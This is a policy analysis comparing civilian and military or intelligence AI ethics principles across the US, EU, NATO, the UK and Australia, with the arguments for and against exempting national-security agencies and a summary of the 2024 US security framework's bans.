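One argument for separate principles is that soldiers already work under a body of law that most civil servants never encounter. Adding rules written for civilian uses, such as handling benefit claims, might create more confusion than protection. The existing law requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep the harm from an attack proportionate and avoid unnecessary suffering. Commanders can face criminal charges for breaking it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the 2019 advice behind the Pentagon's ethical principles, describes the legal advisers, reporting duties and investigations that support this law.

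The argument that existing military rules already cover AI works well for combat and poorly for almost everything else. The Atlantic Council notes that the law of armed conflict covers AI in operations, while civil law may still decide questions of liability elsewhere. The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that the Pentagon's existing ethics framework dealt with weapons and lethal force, and that the department had no formal equivalent for non-combat work, including surveillance, logistics, training, personnel and office administration. The Board also expected most autonomous systems to have nothing to do with lethal force.

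The gap is wider for intelligence agencies. The AI Act's preamble cites international law to justify the military exclusion but not the national security one. This distinction is reasonable because the laws of war don't apply when an agency screens its own country's residents in peacetime.

Even in combat, the law mostly governs conduct rather than engineering. The principle of proportionality, for example, does not specify how many test images are enough. Defence ministries can reply that they fill in such details themselves, through policies like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews of new weapons. That is a good reply where the details exist. The law of armed conflict therefore supports keeping civilian rules away from targeting decisions, provided the military has its own rules for testing, but it has no bearing on administrative uses such as a payroll model.

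### Secrecy

If an army's image recognition model fails to detect tanks under a certain kind of netting, publishing that test result would show enemies how to hide their tanks. The Atlantic Council raises a subtler concern about public registers of AI systems. Even if a government leaves its military models off the register, entries for the commercial or open-source models they are built on could help a hostile state that gained access. The White House planned a classified annex to NSPM-11 and allowed officials to keep some testing methods unpublished.

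But secrecy is a reason to limit who reads a test result, not a reason to skip the test. An agency can test a model, assess its impact and monitor it on a classified network, then report to an inspector or a parliamentary committee with the right clearance. West Germany's intelligence services did something similar with wiretaps in the 1970s. In NSPM-12, the White House ordered every agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it annually and make it available to the director of the NSA. The inventory covers computer systems in general and need not identify AI uses, but it suggests that agencies can compile a secret list without too much danger.

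Defenders can reasonably reply that every additional reader is a possible leak, and that an agency cannot confidentially notify the person affected, because that person is the one who would learn the secret. The Hitchens case showed that even honest answers to people who are harmless can expose those who are not. Secrecy can therefore justify delaying or withholding notice to individuals, but for testing and assessment it justifies only keeping the reports confidential.

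### The nature of the work

Some civilian principles make little sense for spies and soldiers. An intelligence service cannot ask a foreign general for consent to read his email, and a principle against causing harm does not suit a missile, which is designed to cause it.

The Defense Innovation Board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an advantage large enough to deter enemies from starting a fight, not a fight on equal terms. The Board recommended "equitable" instead and limited the principle to unintended bias, since a targeting system should be biased towards combatants and away from civilians.

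The Board also defended the vague phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" as the standard for human control. It quoted the American delegation to 2016 talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that no single level of control suits every weapon. The right level depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it and how close civilians are. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea plausibly needs less supervision than a drone over a city.

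However, the Board thought that its principle on bias might apply more to non-combat systems than to combat ones, and its cautionary examples came from civilian life. Idaho had used an automated tool to allocate disability benefits that relied on flawed data and contained statistical errors. A judge ruled in 2016 that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights. Amazon had built an experimental recruitment model that favoured men. The Board feared that promotion models trained on old personnel records could fail in the same way, and wanted staff to be able to dispute the results. Bad data could harm a sergeant seeking promotion in much the same way as it harmed people claiming benefits in Idaho.

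Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue in *Taming the Killer Robot* that military and civilian developers use comparable methods for comparable tasks, and run the same risks of misrecognition and biased data. They also think the public exaggerates the difference between military and civilian ethics. They are probably right about the engineering, but military and civilian uses still differ on consent and intended harm. The nature of the work is therefore a good reason to modify requirements about consent and harm, but not to drop testing, documentation or monitoring.

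### Speed and competition

Both American parties have cited the fear of losing to rivals, and they drew opposite conclusions from it. In NSM-25, the White House (2024) warned that ceding America's technological edge would harm national security and erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide, but President Biden still issued a framework of bans and minimum practices alongside the memorandum. In NSPM-11, the White House under President Trump rescinded that framework, complaining of "undue bureaucracy" while rivals deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to speed first. Fear of losing to rivals is compatible with either policy, so it cannot alone decide between them.

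Critics doubt that much protection remains. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum more charitably, as a way to manage the government's dependence on AI companies whose products it cannot replicate rather than as deregulation. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing but leaves the details to later policies.

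The best available evidence on how much safeguards slow agencies down is indirect, and it points to purchasing rules as a large obstacle. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) reports a survey of 111 people at commercial AI firms. About 88% agreed at least somewhat that competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one. One interviewee had waited about two years for a decision on a proposal. The survey did not measure delays from ethics or testing rules, so it does not rule them out. But a government that wanted to move faster might do better to start by changing its purchasing rules.

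The Defense Innovation Board rejected the idea that ethics reduces military effectiveness. It cited the American navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had sailed for more than five decades without a reactor accident. The example favors the Board's case, but it shows that strict safety rules and military strength can coexist.

Speed is a better argument in an emergency. A unit under attack cannot wait for an impact assessment, so there should be a quick way to skip one, with an expiry date and a report afterwards. The White House's NSPM-11 already has a similar exception for suppliers. Agencies can keep using a supplier for up to a year when they would otherwise have to drop it, but the agency head must report each exception in writing within 30 days. The same approach could probably work for skipped assessments.

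### Trust

In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage, and the company ended its involvement. The following year the Defense Innovation Board said that adopting principles would help build trust inside and outside the Pentagon and improve relations with universities and companies. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that the Board's guidance was partly meant to reassure the public. The Board also hoped that other nations would make similar commitments, and officials from allied countries joined the working group behind the principles.

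AI companies seem to trust the Pentagon. In Bowne's survey, 76% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that their firm trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, and 65% agreed at least somewhat that their firm was comfortable with lethal uses of its product. None of the 15 people Bowne interviewed afterwards described ethics as an absolute deal-breaker, and they talked more about intellectual property than about ethics.

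It is less clear that the principles were responsible. Bowne, who was serving in the American military, had nothing from before the Pentagon adopted them to use as a comparison, and not all the interviewees had heard of them. Several did value the fact that the law of armed conflict supports the Pentagon's principles, unlike those of a commercial customer.

A defence ministry that wants suppliers and allies to trust it has a reason to make additional promises, but exempting it from everyone else's rules is unlikely to increase their trust.

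### What each reason supports

| Reason | Full exclusion from the general rules | Modified rule | Confidential reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal competence | From EU law, yes; within the US executive branch, no | Not needed | Not needed |
| Law of armed conflict | For combat decisions, if military rules exist | For support work close to combat | No |
| Secrecy | No | For notice to individuals | For testing, assessments and inventories |
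| Nature of the work | No | For consent, notice and intended harm | No |
| Speed | No | For emergencies, with short waivers | No |
| Trust | No | No, it supports extra commitments | No |

The two reasons that can support full exclusion do not apply to domestic security work in the United States. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security answer to the same president as the civilian agencies, and they are not usually engaged in armed conflict. The remaining reasons for exempting their AI are secrecy, the nature of the work and speed, which together justify a modified rule with some confidential reporting rather than full exclusion.

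### The political explanation

If the official reasons are too narrow to justify the exclusions, politics may explain the rest. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies can make a general AI law hard to pass, because they can cite threats that they cannot discuss in public and have influence with ministers who can delay a bill. An exemption removes most of their objections and lets the law pass without agreement on how to test a targeting model.

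The history of the AI Act fits this explanation. According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stages of the talks between the EU institutions. But ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, had already found the argument from international law in a compromise text by the Slovenian presidency of the Council, the body in which member governments negotiate EU laws. The governments whose agencies stood to benefit therefore supplied part of the justification. This doesn't prove the justification was insincere, since governments may well believe that national security is their own responsibility.

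The Council of Europe is a better test of whether legal competence was the main motive. Its founding statute excludes national defence from its remit, but not national security, and its human rights court has ruled on secret surveillance since *Klass*. If competence were the main motive, the Council's AI treaty should at least have covered the intelligence services without much argument. But EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), a guest article by ECNL, reported that negotiators for both the EU and the Council of Europe were considering the same exclusion, and warned of a "huge regulatory gap". Since the Council had no such legal obstacle on national security, this suggests that competence was not the only motive.

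Exempting national security agencies can still be worthwhile if it gets a general law passed, because a law with an exemption may protect far more people than a bill that fails. No one can know whether the AI Act would have passed without its national security exclusion. But once the agencies are exempt, they have little reason to negotiate a separate set of rules.

### The two-tier critique

Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* sets out the main American criticism. Its two authors had taken part in a Senate forum on AI and national security. They objected that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the draft policy that followed it essentially exempted the national security agencies, including significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

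They first argued that facial recognition, social media monitoring and risk scores for travellers directly affect people in the United States, whatever legal category the systems belong to. They also considered the civilian safeguards quite basic: assess the impact, test the system in real conditions, reduce discrimination, train staff, consult those affected and offer recourse. They saw no good reason to excuse an agency from all of these at once, and expected a separate set of rules to be less protective.

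They also thought the agencies had not earned the benefit of the doubt. DHS used secret algorithms to pick out travellers for extra scrutiny, and signed a $3.4 million contract for algorithms to score social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. In 2017 the department's inspector general criticised it for not measuring whether five pilot programmes for monitoring social media worked. The FBI had contracted with Clearview AI, a company that built its facial recognition database from photos it collected from the internet without consent.

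This is good evidence that security agencies sometimes use unproven tools on the public, but weaker evidence that separate principles are to blame, because most of these programmes predate both sets of rules. The article also cites six reported false arrests of Black people after police used facial recognition, but ordinary police forces can make that mistake without a national security exemption.

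The prediction of weaker rules at first seemed partly wrong, because the 2024 framework covered some of the border and terrorism uses that had raised concern. The prediction later looked more accurate, because the framework lasted less than two years while the civilian policy remained in force.

### One set of principles, or a common baseline

Some defenders of military AI also want the two sets of principles to be closer. Galliott and colleagues ask why, if AI can have dual uses, its ethical principles cannot have a "dual implementation". They propose eleven principles for military AI, based largely on civilian ones, which armed forces could apply differently where the setting demands it. They say a military may need to override limits that apply to businesses when it operates internationally, but should follow the same privacy and data-sharing rules as the police when it uses AI at home.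 The Australian military already defers to the civil aviation regulator when it flies small and medium-sized drones in Australian airspace.

They also claim that democratic armed forces test new technology at least as stringently as civilian developers do, because they need it to work. This is plausible for weapons, which armies have strong reason to test because a misfire could kill their own soldiers. The incentive is much weaker for a watch list, where a wrong match mostly harms someone outside the agency. As the three concede, principles cannot specify how to carry them out. Two agencies could endorse the same eleven principles and have very different safeguards.

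The common baseline proposed in Just Security addresses this problem by having agencies share requirements as well as principles. Every agency would follow the same minimum standards, with "only narrow—and transparent—modifications" that a specific security need strictly justified. Congress would create an independent body to check this, similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. An agency could still withhold notice from a suspected spy, but it would have to list and explain that departure, and the other standards would still apply.

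American cybersecurity policy already works roughly like this. Under NSPM-12, the White House requires national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's civilian standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems provides otherwise. In 1987, by contrast, Congress excluded these systems from the civilian standards.

In cybersecurity, a civilian standard applies wherever the special rules for national security leave a gap. NSPM-11 set no such default for AI, so gaps in the AI rules may go unfilled.

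The comparison is limited because agencies want strong cybersecurity to protect themselves, whereas many AI safeguards protect outsiders from the agencies. The cybersecurity committee also does not have to publish its departures, and three of its four members come from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If a similar committee could secretly approve any AI departure it liked, the baseline might add paperwork but constrain agencies no more than an exclusion would.

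### When civilian rules fit badly

Defenders of separate principles also argue that a civilian rule that fits badly can be worse than one written for national security. A right to human review and appeal makes sense for a benefits decision but not for a system that has seconds to stop a missile. If agencies constantly need waivers from a rule, their staff may stop taking the other rules seriously.

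Civilian checklists also leave out dangers that matter in war. The Defense Innovation Board worried that fast AI systems on opposing sides could escalate a crisis before leaders could find a way out. It suggested limits on the force a system may use, layers of authorisation, and technical brakes modelled on the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices hit set thresholds. An impact assessment for a welfare office doesn't need to cover any of this. Galliott and colleagues want weapons that fail safely, and cite the 2007 malfunction of an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun, which killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise.

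These are good arguments for writing special military rules, but not for abandoning the shared ones. A weapon can need both a limit on escalation and a record of its training data. The Atlantic Council, which writes from a defence perspective and received sponsorship from the AI company PrimerAI, recommends that defence technical standards match civilian ones as far as possible, and that the military adopt civilian tools for assessing risk and safety. It argues that this would lower costs, make commercial products easier to use and reduce problems where military and civilian aircraft share airspace.

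The case for purpose-built rules over adapted ones also depends on governments having written them. The Pentagon has one for autonomous weapons, but the EU's AI Act leaves rules for intelligence agencies to the 27 member governments.

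## How do the two sets differ in what they say?

Civilian and security principles say fairly similar things. Nearly all call for reliable systems, human responsibility and some effort to reduce bias. They differ most on what a government owes people outside the agency that uses the AI. The security principles promise the public little information, and promise almost nothing to someone harmed by a system. The gap is narrower in the United States, because the American civilian principles of 2020 are also weak on these points.

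### The civilian principles

The OECD's five principles are that AI should:

- benefit people and the planet;
- respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity;
- be open enough for people to understand its results and challenge them;
- work securely and safely throughout its life; and
- have organisations and individuals who answer for it.

When the OECD revised its AI principles in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

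Executive Order 13960 set nine principles for American civilian agencies. Their AI must be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable.

Australia published eight voluntary AI principles for businesses and government in 2019. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) lists them as wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Contestability means that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or results. The principles have since gained some force inside government because the Digital Transformation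 Agency (2026) is phasing in rules under which agencies assess their AI uses against them.

### The security principles

The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, which Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, quotes in full. In short:

- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
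- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works, with the help of "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, with a way to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave.

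In their six AI principles, the American intelligence agencies pledge to respect the law and act with integrity, be transparent and accountable, be objective and equitable, keep AI human-centred, make it secure and resilient, and draw on science and technology. They promise the public "appropriate" transparency, within the limits of security. They also stress human judgement where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights.

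The NATO military alliance agreed on six AI principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists five principles. "Human-centricity" means assessing a system's effects on everyone, including the targets of military action. "Responsibility" requires clear lines of human control and accountability. "Understanding" requires relevant people to understand systems and their outputs. The other two are "bias and harm mitigation" and "reliability". The ministry applies all five to its uses of AI, from combat to office administration.

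After a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations, Australia's defence scientists proposed five "facets" of ethical military AI, each with a question: who is responsible for the AI, how it is controlled, how people can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how its actions are recorded. This framework was technical advice and did not represent the government's views. The Australian Department of Defence issued an official policy in March 2026. *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* commits the department to lawfulness, "values-based principles" and proportionate controls. The department's summary of the policy, *Artificial intelligence*, puts individual accountability first among those principles.

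### Side by side

In the table below, "partly" means that a set of principles only implies the point, covers it by referring to other laws, or limits it for reasons such as secrecy. "Users" are the people who operate a system or rely on its output. The last column covers the Australian scientists' five facets and the topics listed under them.

| Topic | OECD | US civilian | Australia civilian | Pentagon | US intelligence | NATO | UK defence | Australia defence |
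|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness or bias | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Privacy | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation to users | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
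| Transparency to the public | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Redress for people affected | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ability to switch a system off | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. The American civilian order deals with bias and privacy only by requiring agencies to obey civil rights and privacy laws, so it gets "partly" for both. The Pentagon has no separate principle on legality because it treats existing law as the foundation for all five of its principles. Devitt and Copeland found no equivalent of the defence facet on law in Australia's civilian principles, although those principles mention human rights and privacy rights.

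How much the two sets differ depends on which civilian principles are used for comparison. The Pentagon's principles omit privacy, public transparency and redress, all of which the OECD's include. They omit much less of what is in the American civilian order, which also lacks redress and is less direct about bias. American civilian agencies must now offer a right of appeal in some cases, but that requirement came from later policy, so comparing only the 2020 principles would miss one of the largest differences between civilian and national security rules.

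### From "transparent" to "traceable"

The OECD's transparency principle is about telling people enough to understand and challenge an AI system's results. A traceable system has good enough records for someone to reconstruct how its developers built it and how it reached a result. Transparency and traceability both require information about the system, but for different audiences.

The Pentagon's version is meant to inform "relevant personnel". It uses the word "transparent" to describe methods and documentation, but doesn't require the Pentagon to show these to anyone outside. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft covered a smaller group, "technical experts", so the Pentagon widened the principle when it adopted it, though only among its own people and those who work with them.

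Executive Order 13960 is good evidence that documenting AI and disclosing information about it are separate duties. Under its principle on responsibility and traceability, agencies should document the design and use of AI. Under another principle, they should disclose relevant information to Congress and the public, as far as practicable and subject to secrecy. The Pentagon's five principles, from the same year and administration, contain only the duty to document.

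HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) uses an imagined case to show how traceability can help. AI software on a submarine cannot classify a boat seen through the periscope as military or civilian. A heat map over the image shows that the software leans towards "military" because of a harpoon, which helps the crew recognise that it is a fishing boat.

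The people on the fishing boat learn nothing, and there would be no sensible way to tell them during a patrol. But a promotion model could also satisfy the Pentagon's principle if its engineers could trace every step of a decision, even if a sergeant who was passed over never learned that a model was involved.

Other defence organisations fall in between. The UK Ministry of Defence says "absolute transparency" is neither desirable nor practicable, but wants its systems' functions and intended uses to be as transparent as national security allows. It also extends the duty of understanding to suppliers, allied forces and civilians. Under the Australian framework, investigators should be able to "rewind" a decision after something goes wrong. Records should be open to audit by the appropriate levels of government and, "where appropriate", available to the public.

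Traceability is valuable in its own right, and transparency can mean little without it. An accident investigator needs the training data, the test results and a log of what the system did, so a public notice that an agency uses AI is of little help. The problem with the Pentagon's principle is that it provides traceability without much transparency.

### What "governable" adds

"Governable" looks like the most distinctively military of the Pentagon's principles. Weapons that misbehave can kill people within seconds, so the need for a way to stop them is obvious. NATO's principle of governability is nearly the same and includes disengaging or deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways.

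Civilian governments share the idea behind the Pentagon's "governable" principle, though not the label. Under "regularly monitored", Executive Order 13960 tells agencies to keep mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI if its performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use or with the order itself, which includes the principle of lawfulness. That trigger is broader than the Pentagon's, which is "unintended behavior". A surveillance tool that did exactly what its designers wanted, but violated people's rights, would meet the order's trigger and arguably not the Pentagon's.

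The OECD's 2024 addition brought the civilian principles even closer to the national security ones. Britain's defence ministry requires defined means of human control throughout a system's life. These could include an off switch, but the ministry does not explicitly require one.

The Pentagon also softened the draft written by its advisers on the Defense Innovation Board. The board wanted people or automatic mechanisms to be able to shut down systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon removed the reference to escalation and no longer specified that shutdown could be human or automated. The board had also asked the department to "avoid" unintended bias, and the Pentagon promised to "minimize" it. The change on bias may be realistic, since nobody knows how to remove all bias. Deleting "escalatory" is harder to explain that way, although the phrase "unintended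 behavior" still covers escalation that nobody intended.

The "governable" principle requires that a system can be shut down, but does not specify who may shut it down, how quickly, or when they must.

### What the comparative studies counted

Several researchers have compared AI principles more systematically. Their results broadly agree with the account above, but depend heavily on which documents they chose and how they grouped the words.

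In one of the two best-known surveys of general guidelines, both from 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues examined 84 documents from companies, governments and research institutions. *Charting the way forward* (Marijan, 2021), a report for the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, lists their counts. Transparency, the most common principle, appeared in 73 of the documents and was missing from 11. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and accountability in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

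*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) used a smaller and more selective sample of 21 major guidelines from the previous five years. The sample included the OECD's principles and texts from the EU, the United States and China, but left out most documents with a purely national focus. The paper counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it for at least a paragraph, unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, and transparency in 15.

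Two surveys from the same year found privacy in 56% and 81% of the documents they covered. Their samples and coding differed. Jobin and colleagues, for example, counted explainability as part of transparency, while Hagendorff counted it separately and found it in only 10 guidelines. Both figures are valid, but the gap between them suggests that a twenty-point difference between civilian and military principles could easily come from the method.

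Hagendorff also noticed that the most common issues were those with technical fixes available or under development, such as software that checks for bias. This may help explain why civilian and military principles agree so readily on reliability. Engineers already know how to test for it, whereas a right of appeal requires an institution to hear appeals.

The study covering the most countries came from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence*, Anand and Deng (2023) checked whether 193 states had adopted AI principles and found that 26 had. Twelve of the 26 were in the UN's Western group, eleven were in the Asia-Pacific group, and none were in Africa.

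To compare the two sets, the researchers drew up a list from the principles of 11 intergovernmental bodies, then adjusted it to fit the states' own texts. The final list had 26 categories, each with a short definition that represented the "lowest common denominator" of how states understood it. They counted a state as having a principle even if it only mentioned the principle when explaining another.

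| Principle in the UNIDIR study | States that had it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Impartiality | 25 |
| Explainability | 21 |
| Safety | 20 |
| Human oversight, judgement or control | 19 |
| Compliance with law | 18 |
| Privacy | 17 |
| Traceability | 17 |
| Public engagement | 9 |
| Redundancy (being able to carry on if the AI fails) | 2 |

This is decent evidence that governments share a core vocabulary, and that "traceability" is common outside the Pentagon. It can't show how civilian and defence principles differ, because only the American and British sets were written for defence. The other 24 were national principles that did not exclude military use, and the researchers left out Russia's code of ethics because it does.

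The set of 26 texts includes both defence and general principles, which is reasonable because there were too few defence principles to analyse alone. But most of the texts are general, so agreement among them is only weak evidence about what armies and intelligence agencies accept.

### Studies of defence documents

Stanley-Lockman, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the United States with six allies: France, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Stanley-Lockman relied on close reading rather than counting, separated each document's main principles from topics mentioned only in passing, and warned against treating a missing topic as disagreement.

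The allies agreed on the need to obey existing law, keep humans central, look for ethical risks during design, and reduce those risks with technical measures throughout a system's life. They differed mostly in how much they borrowed from civilian rules. The Australian scientists included contestability as a topic, Canada's defence department was subject to the government's algorithmic impact assessment, and some European countries chose to apply the GDPR to their defence sectors.

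The documents were of quite different kinds, however. For Canada, the best available source was a framework for assessing human enhancement technologies, which could include devices or drugs for soldiers. The Dutch source was a list of risks rather than principles. When the same topic appears in these documents and in the Pentagon's principles, it suggests that the governments share a concern, but it is weak evidence that they share a commitment.

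Marijan's report covers the 13 founding members of the AI Partnership for Defense, an American-led group of friendly democracies, plus Germany, Spain and the EU. Its list of principles from documents that explicitly discussed defence includes only five of these 16: the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the EU.

Transparency was the most common principle in the general documents, according to the counts by Jobin and colleagues, but it has no entry of its own in the defence list. The closest entry is accountability, which includes "explainability" and "traceable". The defence list also has no entry for avoiding harm, though it has entries for reliability and for being "subject to governance".

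This fits the change in wording at the Pentagon, but the grouping exaggerates it. According to Marijan, the British intelligence agency GCHQ's principles included transparency and accountability, along with fairness, empowerment and privacy. GCHQ seems to be the source for Britain's entries on empowerment and privacy, since the defence ministry had not yet published its principles. The list also includes privacy for the United States, although the Pentagon's five principles do not mention it. The list therefore mixes armies with intelligence agencies, whose principles differ on this point.

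Devitt and Copeland made the most direct comparison of civilian and defence texts within one country, using Australia's eight civilian principles, the five defence facets and the OECD's principles. They found significant overlap on responsibility and trust, and gaps where military work raises questions with no civilian equivalent, such as the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Devitt was also the lead author of the defence framework, so she was partly comparing her own work.

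They found no equivalent of traceability in either civilian set, though they thought both implied it. For the OECD, this seems to be because they used a short summary of its principles. The full 2019 recommendation explicitly includes the traceability of data, processes and decisions.

More recent reviews have had more military principles to work with. HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), from a Dutch security think tank, surveys sets written by national governments and multilateral bodies. A 2025 paper by the German defence supplier HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB reviews both civilian and military principles. It treats military AI as subject to the same principles as civilian AI, with a special focus on some defence matters, and names avoiding harm and individual freedom as the hard cases. The paper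 has no systematic sample, and HENSOLDT, which sells military sensors, has an interest in finding that military AI can be ethical. Still, the paper's conclusion is close to that of the earlier studies.

### Why similar words can mislead

The word "control" can hide disagreement. To the Pentagon, a governable system is one that it can disengage. Stanley-Lockman explains that in France's military AI strategy, "controlled" AI is AI that the country has mastered, which includes not depending on American or Chinese technology. A French officer could therefore consider an American system uncontrolled even if its operators can reliably switch it off.

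The meaning of "responsible" also varies. All eight sets in the table require human responsibility, but the OECD places it on organisations as well as individuals, while the Pentagon places it on its personnel. French defence ethicists have argued that it is irresponsible to rely on technology so heavily that soldiers cannot manage without it. This concern is close to UNIDIR's category of redundancy, which only two states had.

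Words like "appropriate" cause a different problem, because two agencies could adopt identical sentences and reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The Pentagon requires appropriate judgement and an appropriate understanding, and Britain requires systems to be "suitably" reliable. The Defense Innovation Board had good reasons for wanting such flexible wording.

Researchers can also compare only what governments publish. Stanley-Lockman left out Japan and South Korea because they had issued no public views on military AI, and noted that some allies choose not to publicise theirs. The same study reported that Singapore had prepared preliminary principles for its defence establishment in March 2021. UNIDIR's mapping two years later did not count Singapore among the states with defence principles, perhaps because its principles were only preliminary. The samples are also small. The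 OECD has identified more than 930 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, according to the Atlantic Council, but many of these are not statements of principles.

Similar wording also doesn't show whether or how the principles are enforced. Many of the allied documents in the CSET study were technical reports or advisory opinions with no binding force.

### What the security principles leave out

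The security sets omit redress most consistently. None of the four official security sets in the table gives people a way to challenge a decision, and the Australian scientists' framework includes contestability only as a related topic. Public transparency is the next most consistent omission, missing from two of the five security sets and qualified in the other three. The sets vary more on privacy. The British ministry covers it, and the American intelligence agencies promise to follow the rules that protect it.

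Studies that count principles could easily miss the gap between the two sets on redress. Jobin and colleagues grouped "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, so a document that only promised to reduce bias counted the same as one that offered an appeal. UNIDIR put "provision of recourse" in the same category as deactivating a system, so a government that provided for deactivation but had no appeals process would get the same mark as one with both.

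Some omissions follow from the nature of military work. Stanley-Lockman checked the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, a civilian document, for conflicts with defence. Besides the familiar conflicts over harm and unfair advantage, Stanley-Lockman noted that armies deceive their enemies and may not want to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

The study listed no conflicts between defence needs and the EU guidelines on accountability, which includes redress. Elsewhere, however, it found that secrecy may in practice limit people's ability to contest decisions.

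That obstacle is serious for a terrorist watch list, but much less so for a defence ministry's own staff. Britain's ministry applies its AI principles to back-office systems, and the Pentagon's principles cover all of its AI. Neither the British nor the American principles give employees the right to challenge an AI-assisted decision about their pay or promotion, even though employees already know who made the decision and an appeal would reveal nothing to an enemy.

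## How did the American rules split between 2020 and 2026?

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, did not cover AI used in defence or national security systems. Agencies could also decide that systems belonged in this category even if they did not meet the statutory test. For the excluded systems, agencies were to follow other principles, such as those the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted earlier that year.

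So the excluded systems had their own rules, but these were mostly short principles. The rules for civilian systems didn't add much more. The main extra duty was to inventory AI uses, which the order didn't require for the excluded systems. In the inventories for fiscal year 2022, GAO found that agencies had reported only about 200 current uses of AI. Most of the other entries were still plans.

### The two rulebooks of 2024

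The government issued detailed AI requirements for both civilian and national security uses in 2024. Both sets stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. OMB issued its memorandum for civilian uses, M-24-10, in March. According to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the executive order also required White House officials to prepare a separate memorandum on national security. Biden signed that memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October, and the Executive Office of the President issued an accompanying framework of detailed rules.

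The framework covered AI used as a component of a national security system in any department that had one, including Treasury and Commerce. It was a companion to M-24-10 and reused much of the civilian structure, so the differences between the two are fairly easy to see.

On prohibited uses, the security rules were stricter. M-24-10 had no list of banned uses: an agency could use AI for any lawful purpose if it followed the required practices, and had to stop if it could not. The framework had nine bans. Besides inferring emotions, security agencies could not use AI to:

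- profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
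- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers; or
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans added less than they appear to. Two covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The ban on profiling applied only where the exercise of rights was the sole basis, so an agency with a second reason for watching a protester could argue that it was complying. Under the casualty and intelligence bans, an agency could go ahead once it had done the testing or added the warning. The bans on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons were firmer, because testing could not lift them.

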